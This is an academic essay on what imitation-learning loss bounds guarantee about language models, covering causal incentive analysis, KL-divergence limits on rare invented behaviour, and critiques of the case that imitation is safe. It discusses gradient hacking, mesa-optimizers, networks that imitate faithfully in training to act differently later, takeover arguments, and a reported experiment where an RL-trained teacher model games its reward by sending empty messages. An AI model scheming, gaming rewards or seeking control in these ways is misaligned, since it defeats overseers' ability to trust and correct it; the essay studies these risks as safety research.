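# Perfect imitation and the trained network: what guarantees at the loss optimum say about real predictors

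## What is guaranteed for a perfect imitator

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from a record of what someone else did. Large language models are first trained this way. Engineers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust a neural network so that, at each position in the text, it gives high probability to the token that came next. This is called next-token prediction. Researchers in robotics and driving call the same method behaviour cloning. In driving, for example, they log the situations a human driver met and what the driver did in each, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. The people or systems whose behaviour is recorded are the demonstrators, and the imitation objective is to give high probability to what they did next.

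Imitation interests AI safety researchers because it seems to avoid a problem with training by results. A system rewarded when users click can get more reward by changing the users, whereas a system trained to match a record cannot change the record. This intuition rests on two separate claims. The first is that the training score never improves because of something the system brought about in the world, which is true of any network, good or bad, as long as the record stays fixed. The second is that a system that matches the record perfectly behaves as the demonstrators did. This applies only to a perfect imitator, but it is easy to treat it as being as certain as the first claim.

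### Log loss and its minimum

The usual measure of how badly a network predicts is log loss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the data. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The loss on a single token is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for a probability of one eighth, and infinite for a probability of zero.

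Let p(y|x) be the probability that the demonstrators follow a context x with the token y, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives to y. In that context the model's expected log loss is −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x), summed over all tokens. Adding and subtracting log p(y|x) inside the sum splits it in two:

expected log loss = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy of the demonstrators' choice, a measure of how unpredictable they are in that context. It does not contain q, so training cannot reduce it. The term Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. Its average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs, is the model's excess loss, which is its log loss minus the lowest achievable value.

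The KL divergence cannot go below zero, and a short argument shows when it gets there. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q/p for each token that the demonstrators sometimes choose (a model that gives one of these probability zero has infinite loss already). Then

Σ p ln(p/q) = −Σ p ln(q/p) ≥ −Σ p(q/p − 1) = 1 − Σ q ≥ 0

where the last step holds because the model's probabilities for those tokens add up to at most 1. Both inequalities become equalities only if q = p for every such token. The optimum, meaning the predictor with zero excess loss, therefore has no freedom in any context that occurs in the data. It must give each token exactly the demonstrators' probability.

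Suppose that after "would you like a cup of" the demonstrators write "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" the other 30. Their entropy is about 0.88 bits, which is also the average log loss of a model that assigns those same probabilities. A model that assigns 50 per cent to each word loses 1.00 bits, and one that assigns 99 per cent to "tea" and the rest to "coffee" loses 2.00, although "tea" is the best single guess. Log loss penalises a model whose predictions are less varied than the demonstrators' choices. A perfect imitator therefore does everything as often as its demonstrators do, including the things they do rarely.

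A model that matches the demonstrators' probabilities for every next token also produces each whole document with the same frequency as the demonstrators, because a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Given an opening that occurs in the data, such a model never adds a token that no demonstrator would have added there, so it never reaches a context that no demonstrator would have produced.

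Measured log loss is the entropy plus the excess. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing exactly, so a training curve does not show how far a model is from the optimum. The optimum also depends on whether "the data" means a finite file or the process that produced it. Most long passages in a finite file occur only once, so a model that has memorised the file gets the lowest loss on it. The interesting optimum is the one for the process.

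### Causal influence diagrams

Log loss determines what a perfect imitator does, but what training rewards an imitator for is a causal question and needs another tool, the causal influence diagram. This is a drawing of a decision problem, with a node for the decision, a node for the utility (the quantity that a good decision raises) and further nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and arrows into the decision show what the decision-maker can observe. The arrows never form a loop. Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people decide. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) required every arrow to represent cause and effect, and used the diagrams to work out what a machine-learning system could gain from influencing its surroundings.

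The concept that matters for imitation is the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts to show to a user and draws its utility from clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others, and also by way of the user's opinions. It may be easier, for instance, to predict what an emotional user will click on, so that posts which stir up emotion raise the click rate. To find out whether the system has an incentive to control opinions, keep everything as it is under the system's policy (its rule for choosing posts) except for one thing: let the opinions be those the user would have had after some other post, d. Then see whether the expected number of clicks changes. In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in a decision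 context c if, for all optimal policies π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c]

Here U is total utility, and U_{X_d} is total utility when X alone behaves as though the decision had been d. The formula does not specify for which d this has to hold, but *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) both state that one alternative decision is enough. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) illustrates the same idea with two copies of the decision, one that affects the environment only through X and another that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, there is an incentive on X.

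The definition requires the condition to hold "for all optimal policies", so there is no instrumental control incentive on X if even one optimal policy reaches the maximum without X making a difference. A maximiser then doesn't have to work through X. Side effects don't count as incentives either. Even if every optimal policy alters X in the same way, there is no instrumental control incentive on X if X has no bearing on utility.

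The shape of the diagram is often enough to show whether an incentive can exist. Everitt and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forward, runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Compatible" means that some choice of numbers produces the incentive, though perhaps not the numbers that hold in reality. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey's 2024 Oxford doctoral thesis, notes that such graphical criteria are therefore conclusive only when they rule an incentive out, and that they don't measure an incentive's strength. For imitation, the criteria are needed only to rule incentives out.

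### The diagram for imitation

The diagram needs only four nodes. The context, a stretch of recorded text, has arrows to the model's prediction, which is the decision, and to the recorded human token, since what the person wrote next depended on what came before. The prediction and the recorded token each have an arrow to the log score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The arrow from the prediction to the score is the only directed path between them.

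The diagram can also include a node for the outside world, such as readers, markets and institutions. In ordinary training, the prediction is used only to calculate the score. If somebody published each prediction at once and readers acted on it, the diagram would gain an arrow from the prediction to the world. It would not gain one from the world to the score, because a person wrote the recorded token before the model predicted anything. Since no path runs from the prediction through the world to the score, the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on anything in the outside world.

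A predictor would score better if people wrote more predictably, so it would benefit from setting the recorded token if it could. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used a concept based only on this kind of benefit, the intervention incentive. Carey and colleagues objected that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could cause that. The instrumental control incentive requires ability as well as benefit. The predictor lacks that ability because no arrow runs from its prediction to a token that has already been recorded.

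Forecasting the future looks like imitation but has a different causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a question-answering system that receives reward when its answer turns out to be correct. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, investors may lose confidence and cause the company to fail. The answer can affect the reward by changing the world, so a self-fulfilling answer can earn reward. They also examine the counterfactual oracle, a fix that Armstrong proposed in 2017. A coin toss decides whether people read the answer and the reward is zero, or nobody reads it and the system receives its reward once the truth is known. The answer therefore cannot affect the world when the reward depends on the world. Likewise, an imitator that learns from a fixed record cannot affect what it is scored against in any round of its training.

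The diagram also stays this simple because, in ordinary training, the context for the next prediction contains the human's token, whatever the model predicted. Suppose trainers instead let the model write a sentence, asked a person to continue from there, and scored the model's predictions of what the person wrote. The diagram would then have a path from the model's sentence through the person to the score, and a model could improve its score by steering people towards writing things that are easy to predict.

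The criterion covers a single decision, while training involves an enormous number of predictions. Carey extends it by singling out one decision and treating all the others as chance events. If no path runs through a variable in that simpler diagram, the full problem contains no instrumental control incentive on the variable at that decision. With a fixed record, no such path runs through the outside world at any prediction. There is a path through the network's own weights, since each prediction helps determine an update and the update affects later predictions. Gradient hacking, in which a network behaves so that its updates serve an objective of its own, would use that path.

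All this assumes that the diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues mention that someone found sequences of button presses that make Super Mario run arbitrary code, which in principle would let a player rewrite its own reward. If an imitator's predictions could corrupt the scoring program in a similar way, its diagram would be missing an arrow.

### Unpaid conduct and absent conduct

The proof that a missing path means a missing incentive is short and applies to any policy. If no path runs from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, whatever the random factors, so it doesn't change utility through X. If no path runs from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In both cases, the two expectations in the definition are equal. Everitt and colleagues do not use optimality in this half of their 2021 proof.

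Imitation training therefore doesn't give a network a better score for how its predictions affect readers. This is true of every network that training passes through, including the random one at the start, the half-trained one, and the large model that still makes mistakes. It would also be true of a network with schemes of its own.

A predictor may still do something that training does not reward. Carey and colleagues note that an analysis of incentives predicts behaviour, imperfectly, on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Everitt and colleagues, in their less technical account, add that computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm also shape behaviour. For an imitator, it is enough to assume zero excess loss. Any departure from the demonstrators' distribution, in a context that occurs in the data, raises the loss, so a predictor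 with zero excess loss does not depart from it. Without that assumption, unrewarded behaviour may be left over from the network's random initialization, come with a mechanism that lowers the loss elsewhere, or be so rare that it barely raises the loss.

Even a perfect imitator affects its readers. Carey has a separate concept for this, the impact incentive, which is present when every optimal policy leaves a variable measurably far from where some baseline policy would have left it, for whatever reason. His example is a recommender that shows persuasive videos because users already want to click on them, and so changes users' minds without benefiting from the change. A diagram is compatible with an impact incentive when the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs through the variable to the utility. Imitation meets this condition when the predictions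 are published. For example, a perfect imitator of persuasive essayists writes persuasive essays. Optimality guarantees that an imitator has the same influence that the demonstrators' own text would have had.

Another reason for caution is that the verdict depends on what the analyst treats as the decision and the utility. Carey takes an example from Paul Christiano involving Q-learning, in which a system estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws the whole system as one agent that seeks reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path from decision to utility. If the analyst draws only the part that picks the highest estimate, the effect on the future state is a side effect, and there is no instrumental control incentive. The system is the same in both diagrams, and in both its influence on the future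 may be closely suited to its objective.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows how the learning method affects agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. In the same environment, with the same reward, Q-learning learns policies that ignore the overrides, while direct maximisation of total reward can produce policies that work to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt therefore diagram the structure that each learning algorithm optimises, which can differ from the causal structure of the environment. The imitation diagram likewise describes what log loss scores on a fixed record. If some part of the trained network selects outputs by another standard, that part has a different diagram, which may well include a causal path through the world.

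### Three openings

Log loss weights each context by its frequency. The contexts with positive probability make up the support of the training data, and all others have weight zero, so two models can both have zero excess loss and disagree completely outside the support. The definition of the incentive in Carey and colleagues has the same limit, since it considers only decision contexts of positive probability. Real use easily produces contexts outside the support, such as messages from software that did not exist when the data was collected, or instructions written a year later. *CausalNTP* (2026) gives a modest example from a formal setting. It finds that plain next-token prediction performs worse when the order of the tokens at use differs from the order in training, whichever order training used.

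Real networks have positive excess loss even on the support. Because this loss is an average, a small value can reflect slight errors everywhere or severe errors in a few places.

Even a perfect score in every possible context would leave open how the network computes its outputs. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another can compute n(n+1)/2, and no list of inputs and outputs will distinguish them. In the theory of incentives, a policy is likewise only a function from observations to decisions. A network might reach the demonstrators' distribution through a vast store of statistical regularities, by working through the reasoning of a simulated agent, or with the help of a mesa-optimizer, a part that searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective. At the optimum, these networks behave identically on the support, but they may behave differently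 in contexts outside it or after further training on something else.

### Limits that hold at the optimum

A chess player often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. A network trained to the optimum at predicting strong players' moves captures queens as often as they do, although log loss contains no term for winning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a test for intention: an agent intends to influence something if it would not mind following another policy once the effect was guaranteed to happen anyway. By this test, the human player intends the capture, but the clone does not if its utility is the log score. Carey proves that intention in this sense also requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility, and the clone has no such path through the capture.

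The safety of a perfect imitator depends on whom it imitates. Suppose the record contains not chess games but people bargaining, flattering their superiors, hiding their mistakes and clinging to office. If the demonstrator seeks power, a perfect copy does too, in the same circumstances and to the same degree. It does so because the demonstrator's goals shaped the behaviour it copies, not because the imitation objective gives it a separate reason to seek power.

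When the data comes from many demonstrators, a perfect imitator reproduces a mixture of them, and the context determines how much weight each one gets. Given a prompt that reads like a swindler's correspondence, it produces the continuations that such correspondence has in the data, with the same frequencies. Because the match holds in each context and the user chooses the contexts, conduct that makes up a thousandth of the data can fill an entire session. The data also contains no evidence of how the demonstrators would have responded to temptations they never met. For example, if a clerk never had the chance to empty the accounts, a copy of him that does get the chance is outside the support of the data.

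The other limit is that the proof assumes a fixed record. If later training data include a model's outputs, or what people wrote in response to them, the diagram gains the path it lacked, from prediction through the world to a later score, and the proof no longer rules out the incentive. Deployed assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their behavior is not evidence about imitation alone.

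## What a small imitation loss leaves open

The guarantee for a perfect imitator holds at zero excess loss, which no trained network reaches. A small excess loss still rules out some behaviour, and short calculations show how much. They are simplest in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms (about 1.44 bits).

### From tokens to documents

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If it is 0.05 for a model's documents and the demonstrators' documents, then no kind of document can be more than five percentage points more common, or less common, in the model's output than in theirs. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation by KL divergence:

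total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

The KL divergence here is for whole documents, whereas excess loss is an average per token. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so by the chain rule, the divergence over documents is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. An excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token therefore adds up to 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √0.05, or about 0.22.

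A sharper limit applies to things the demonstrators never do. If a model gives probability δ to a kind of document that no demonstrator writes, it has only 1 − δ left for the documents they do write, so the divergence is at least −ln(1 − δ) nats. This means δ is at most 1 − e^(−KL), which is 9.5 per cent when the divergence is 0.1 nats. An excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to that divergence over 1,000 tokens, so it is compatible with a model that writes such a document nearly one time in ten. At 0.002 nats per token, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 2 nats and Pinsker's limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

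The divergence can grow with document length even for very simple models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, construct a family of models with a single adjustable number. They prove that for any rule that picks a member of the family from n training documents of H tokens, there is a demonstrator in the family for which the divergence per document is at least H/4n with probability at least a quarter. When they trained networks on a graph-reasoning task, the final divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length. Researchers can measure the divergence when the demonstrator is a network whose probabilities they can read, but for human text, whose entropy is unknown, a figure such as 0.0001 is an assumption.

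### Rare faults and constant faults

A model could match the demonstrators exactly except in one context in a million, where it gives half its probability to something no demonstrator would do and divides the other half among the demonstrators' choices in the right proportions. Every correct token in that context then has half the probability it should have, which raises the loss there by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Averaged over all contexts, the increase is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, too small to show in a loss reported to four decimal places.

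Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, works from the training text rather than the reported average. A trillion tokens contain about a million of these contexts, and the excess loss on them adds up to about 700,000 nats. Each time one appears, the update pushes against the fault. If the invented behaviour has probability ε, the excess loss is −ln(1 − ε), and its slope with respect to the log-odds of that behaviour is ε. At ε = ½ the push is strong, since the slope can never exceed 1. The push may still fail to remove the fault if the network cannot tell these contexts from ordinary ones, or if the repair would raise the loss elsewhere. If the contexts were ten million times rarer, a trillion tokens would probably contain none, and then no update would oppose the fault.

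Contexts that are rare in training can also come up often in a heavily used service. If a service generates a billion tokens a day, the one-in-a-million contexts would occur about a thousand times daily, and the model would produce the invented behavior in about 500 of them. This assumes that the contexts are as rare in use as in training. Users might change how often they occur, and so might an optimizer inside the network with an aim of its own.

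Suppose a model puts 0.001 of its probability on invented behaviour at every token. This adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to the loss per token. The chance that a 1,000-token output contains no invention is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of outputs contain at least one. The divergence per document is about 1 nat, which limits the probability of things that demonstrators never do to 1 − e^(−1), also about 63 per cent. Since this model reaches the limit, the limit cannot be tightened. The training pressure against the invention is only 0.001 at each token, and in general this pressure is proportional to the probability of the invented behaviour.

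### Missing behaviour and added behaviour

Log loss penalizes a model much more for leaving out something the demonstrators do than for adding something they don't. If the demonstrators do something 1 per cent of the time and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.15 nats. If those two probabilities are swapped, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. As the smaller probability falls to zero, the first divergence grows without limit, while the second stays at about 0.01.

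The loss penalizes omissions more directly than additions because it averages over what the demonstrators did. When the model leaves out something they do, the loss rises each time they do it. Something the model adds never appears in the record, so it raises the loss only by taking probability away from the tokens that do appear.

Chen and colleagues measure omissions with the coverage profile, which is the share of the demonstrators' documents to which the model gives at most 1/N of the right probability. They prove that this share is at most KL/(ln N − 1) for N greater than e. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per document, a model can make at most 1.7 per cent of the demonstrators' documents at least a thousand times too rare. No similar bound exists for additions. With the same 0.1 nats, the model can give 9.5 per cent of its probability to documents that the demonstrators never write,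 and for those documents the ratio of the model's probability to the right one is infinite.

Even for omissions, the average divergence is a poor guide to the extreme cases. In Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

A learner has good reason to keep some probability on things it has never seen. Chen and colleagues describe a coin that rarely lands heads. A short record of tosses may contain no heads, and the model that fits this record best gives heads a probability of zero. That model is nearly right about the coin, but its divergence is infinite. A learner avoids this by hedging, which means giving some probability to behaviour that the demonstrators may never show. This can include things they would refuse to do, because the record contains only what they did and doesn't label what they would refuse.

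### When the model's output becomes its context

In training, the model always continues a demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own, and a single token it generates may take that text outside the support of the demonstrator's distribution.

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 study of behaviour cloning is the classic analysis of this problem. Suppose a driving clone makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the human driver gets into, and one mistake can take the car off the road for good. Over T steps, the clone makes about Tε such mistakes, and each can keep the car off the road for up to T steps, so the total is at most about T²ε steps off the road. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the car spends about 50 steps off the road on average. If the clone could correct every mistake immediately, the average would be 0.1 steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that the quadratic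 bound is tight for some environments with only three states.

The limits on whole documents already include these effects in the sense that they cap the probability that the model ever departs from the demonstrators' behavior, but they don't limit the damage after it does.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which log loss avoids the quadratic growth. Their starting point is the number of recorded runs instead of an error rate per step. Minimising log loss over complete runs amounts to choosing the policy that makes the whole recordings most probable, and this controls the chance that the clone and the expert part company anywhere in a run. If the expert is deterministic (it always does the same thing in the same situation), that chance is the same whether the clone or the expert is driving, because the two runs are identical up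 to the first disagreement. The step from the expert's situations to the clone's is then free. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's shortfall in total reward is at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned, and n is the number of recorded runs. Length does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn one unit of reward, R equals the length and the shortfall grows linearly with it.

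The result assumes that the expert's policy is among those the clone can learn (realizability). It also requires the clone to use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise ln|Π| grows with length and the quadratic bound returns. Language models meet this condition. But human writers are not deterministic, and the guarantee is weaker for random experts. When reward accrues at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length, whatever the learning algorithm. Foster and colleagues show that log loss still improves on this rate if the expert's random choices make little difference to the outcome.

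Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained experts by reinforcement learning to walk in a physics simulator and to play an Atari game, then cloned them at various run lengths. The clones' shortfall, adjusted for the size of the reward, stayed level or shrank slightly as runs got longer. In small tests on generated text, performance also depended little on length, though the pattern was less clear.

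Realizability, the assumption that some available model matches the demonstrators, matters a great deal. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it fails. Error here is squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions over whole sequences. In the paper's examples, the best available model has error ε², but minimising log loss picks a model with error of order Hε², where H is the sequence length, up to the level at which the imitation is worthless. In the worst case, minimising log loss excludes a nearly perfect model because that model gives zero probability to one thing the demonstrators do, and selects a poor model that gives everything some probability.

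The data contain enough information for some method to avoid this growth, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training objective that sums a separate loss for each token can bring the factor much below H. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor, even for a simple class of models.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

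A different failure remains even at zero excess loss. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

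When the model chooses the box itself, it picks at random, matching the record. It then predicts the prize with certainty, because the opened box always held the prize in the record, but the correct probability is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which is valid for the expert's choices but not for its own. Half the time a frog appears. That sequence has probability zero in the training data, so a perfect fit to the data does not determine what the model does next. A perfect predictor stays within the support of the training distribution when it writes a whole document alone, but it can leave that support once something else supplies part of the text.

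Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions, and their second example shows how they reinforce themselves. A slot machine has five arms. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The lack of reward divides by three the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best. But the model also counts its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it, and this multiplies those odds by six. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model settled on the wrong arm. When Ortega and colleagues had the model learn only from the rewards and not from its own pulls, all three runs moved towards the best arm.

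The same can happen in conversation. People write with knowledge and intentions that their text doesn't show, and a model treats its own earlier sentences as if such a person had written them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that it's tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The bias is small if the text reveals enough about what the writer knew. Otherwise, they say, it remains however large the model is and however much data it has. They propose letting the model act during training and having an expert show what they would have done at each point. They consider it an open problem to learn the same thing from recordings alone.

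*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related difficulty with asking a predictor for successful behaviour, which it calls predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose that most chess players in the data who sacrifice their queen lose, because only a few know how to follow it up. The sacrifice then predicts defeat, so a predictor asked to continue a winning game will avoid it even where it is the best move.

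### Guarantees for Bayesian imitators

The strongest positive results concern learners that keep many hypotheses about the demonstrator at once. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of possible demonstrators, gives each a prior weight, and predicts with the weighted average of all of them, changing the weights as data arrive. Let μ be the true demonstrator, w(μ) its prior weight, and ξ the average. Since μ is one of the terms in the average, ξ gives any text x at least the probability w(μ)μ(x). So ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w(μ)), and averaging over texts from the demonstrator gives

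KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

for text of any length. The predictor's total excess loss, over its whole life, is finite.

If the prior weight of the truth is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as it might be when a 1,000-bit program describes the demonstrator, the total is at most 693 nats. Over a trillion tokens, that is less than a billionth of a nat per token. But 693 nats is also enough for the predictor to give half its probability, on a thousand occasions, to something the demonstrator would never do. The bound does not restrict when these occasions occur, so they could all come in new situations after years of good prediction. Describing the world's writers would also take more than 1,000 bits. If it takes a billion, the bound allows 0.0007 nats per token over a trillion tokens, which is enough for half of all 1,000-token documents to contain an invention.

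Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to avoid such inventions. It keeps only the more probable models of the demonstrator, those whose current weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models that are at least as probable. Its probability of choosing an action is the lowest that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if it keeps two models, one giving tea 0.7 and coffee 0.3 and the other giving tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4, it chooses tea with probability 0.6, chooses coffee with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1.

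If the true demonstrator is among the models kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among those models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that requests for help become rare, and that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Their results hold even if the environment does not restart after a mistake, whereas earlier theory assumed that it does.

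The bounds in these theorems are far from practical. In a toy example about restaurant recommendations, with about half a million demonstrator models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and none of the simulated clients left. The theorem on requests limits the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. For this example the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so a request at every step would still have satisfied it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds grow steeply as the prior weight of the true demonstrator shrinks. They say the main weaknesses are the assumption that the true demonstrator is on the list and the need to choose α well without knowing that weight.

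### The case that imitation is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to distinguish from a human in both respects, and an advanced imitator would probably imitate too well to be so easily distinguished. They conclude that arguments for the opposite view need unusual rigour, and they reply to six such arguments.

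Two of the six arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues first that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that the part of the system making these decisions might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so a simple model of their effects would include only effects inside it. Yudkowsky also argues that a system that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine only returns a plan for the goal and actions it is given, and something else would have to carry out the plan.

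Paul Christiano's argument is that a predictor that considers a great many explanations of its data will include one in which intelligent beings generate the data and will insert a few well-timed errors for their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation is that the data come directly from the kind of world those beings would be copying. They also consider an argument from a story by Gwern Branwen, that a model might take itself to be a character in a tale about a superintelligence that conquers the world. They reply that the human authors the model imitates could not write a plan that worked.

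David Krueger suggests that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to explain the whole dataset, and that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world. They expect an advanced learner to make any small change to the model that would explain the data better. The rare-fault example partly supports this reply, since a million encounters with a fault give gradient descent many chances to remove it, but it offers no support for contexts that never come up in training.

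The remaining argument, which they reconstruct from work by Hubinger and colleagues, describes a network that imitates well during training only so that it can act differently later. They reply that predicting humans does not require the beliefs such a network would need, and that training would gradually remove the part that schemes. They are less confident of this last point because it depends on the network's architecture.

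A low log loss does not rule out rare disasters, although the opening argument treats good imitation as if it did. A model that does something catastrophic in one document in a million may add only about a millionth of a nat per document to its loss, so by that measure it is still an excellent imitator. But a takeover would take a long series of well-chosen actions, and an occasional strange token is no reason to expect a competent plan to follow. The danger depends on some mechanism that produces such plans, which is why most of the six arguments concern whether the imitator contains a goal-directed part.

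The claim about human history has a similar gap. The people in the record never had the chance to take total control over humanity, just as the clerk never had the chance to empty the accounts, so the data cannot show what a copy of them would do with that chance.

### Optimising on top of an imitator

Rare invented behaviour becomes more dangerous when another process searches for it. Developers often start from a network trained by imitation, the base model, and train it further to earn reward, which is called reinforcement learning. To keep the new system from drifting too far, they penalise or limit the KL divergence from it to the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models were trained this way in 2024, and they show why the method can fail when the base model only approximates trusted people.

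Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Imitation makes KL(trusted‖base) small, which still allows the base model to do things the trusted people never do. The limit on the new system makes KL(new‖base) small, which still allows it to do things the base model sometimes does. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, the base model and the new system both take it one time in a thousand, and all three otherwise behave identically. Then KL(trusted‖base) is about 0.001 nats and KL(new‖base) is zero, but KL(new‖trusted) is infinite.

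Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable demonstrator, with more weight on those with short programs. Any demonstrator model can be altered by adding a clause to its program that makes it start maximising a given reward once a certain event has happened for the first time. Until that event, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, so no amount of data can lower its weight relative to the original. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the altered models keep at least about a billionth of the weight. A system trained by reinforcement learning can then adopt the reward-maximising behaviour after the event for a one-time penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long the behaviour continues. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen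 and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and they trained another copy, playing a teacher, to earn reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to reply with nothing. The scoring program rated these empty replies as neutral and gave them half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, most of the teacher's divergence came early in the conversation, and staying silent after that added very little. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time.

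Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. If they are right, the silent teacher is further from real teachers than from the model of them. In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the untrained base model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly.

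This is consistent with the case for plain imitation, since the base model would rarely produce such a silent teacher when sampled directly. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of a behavior that imitation had left unlikely but possible. The proposed remedy uses the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper as the base model. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic problems.

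### What gradient training does not supply

Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule apply to any model, regardless of how it was trained, but the stronger guarantees depend on assumptions that gradient-trained networks mostly don't satisfy.

The Bayesian bound and the cautious imitator both need the true demonstrator to be on the list of hypotheses. A network of fixed size almost certainly cannot represent the process that produced the internet's text exactly, and Rohatgi and colleagues find that errors grow with length in this situation. A trained network also keeps only one setting of its weights and has no list of rival demonstrators with prior weights. The quantity w(μ) therefore has no direct meaning for it, and it can't take the lowest of several probabilities or ask for help when its hypotheses disagree. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks together might approximate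 the list, but where a catastrophe is possible they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Networks trained in the same way on the same text might all share the same invention.

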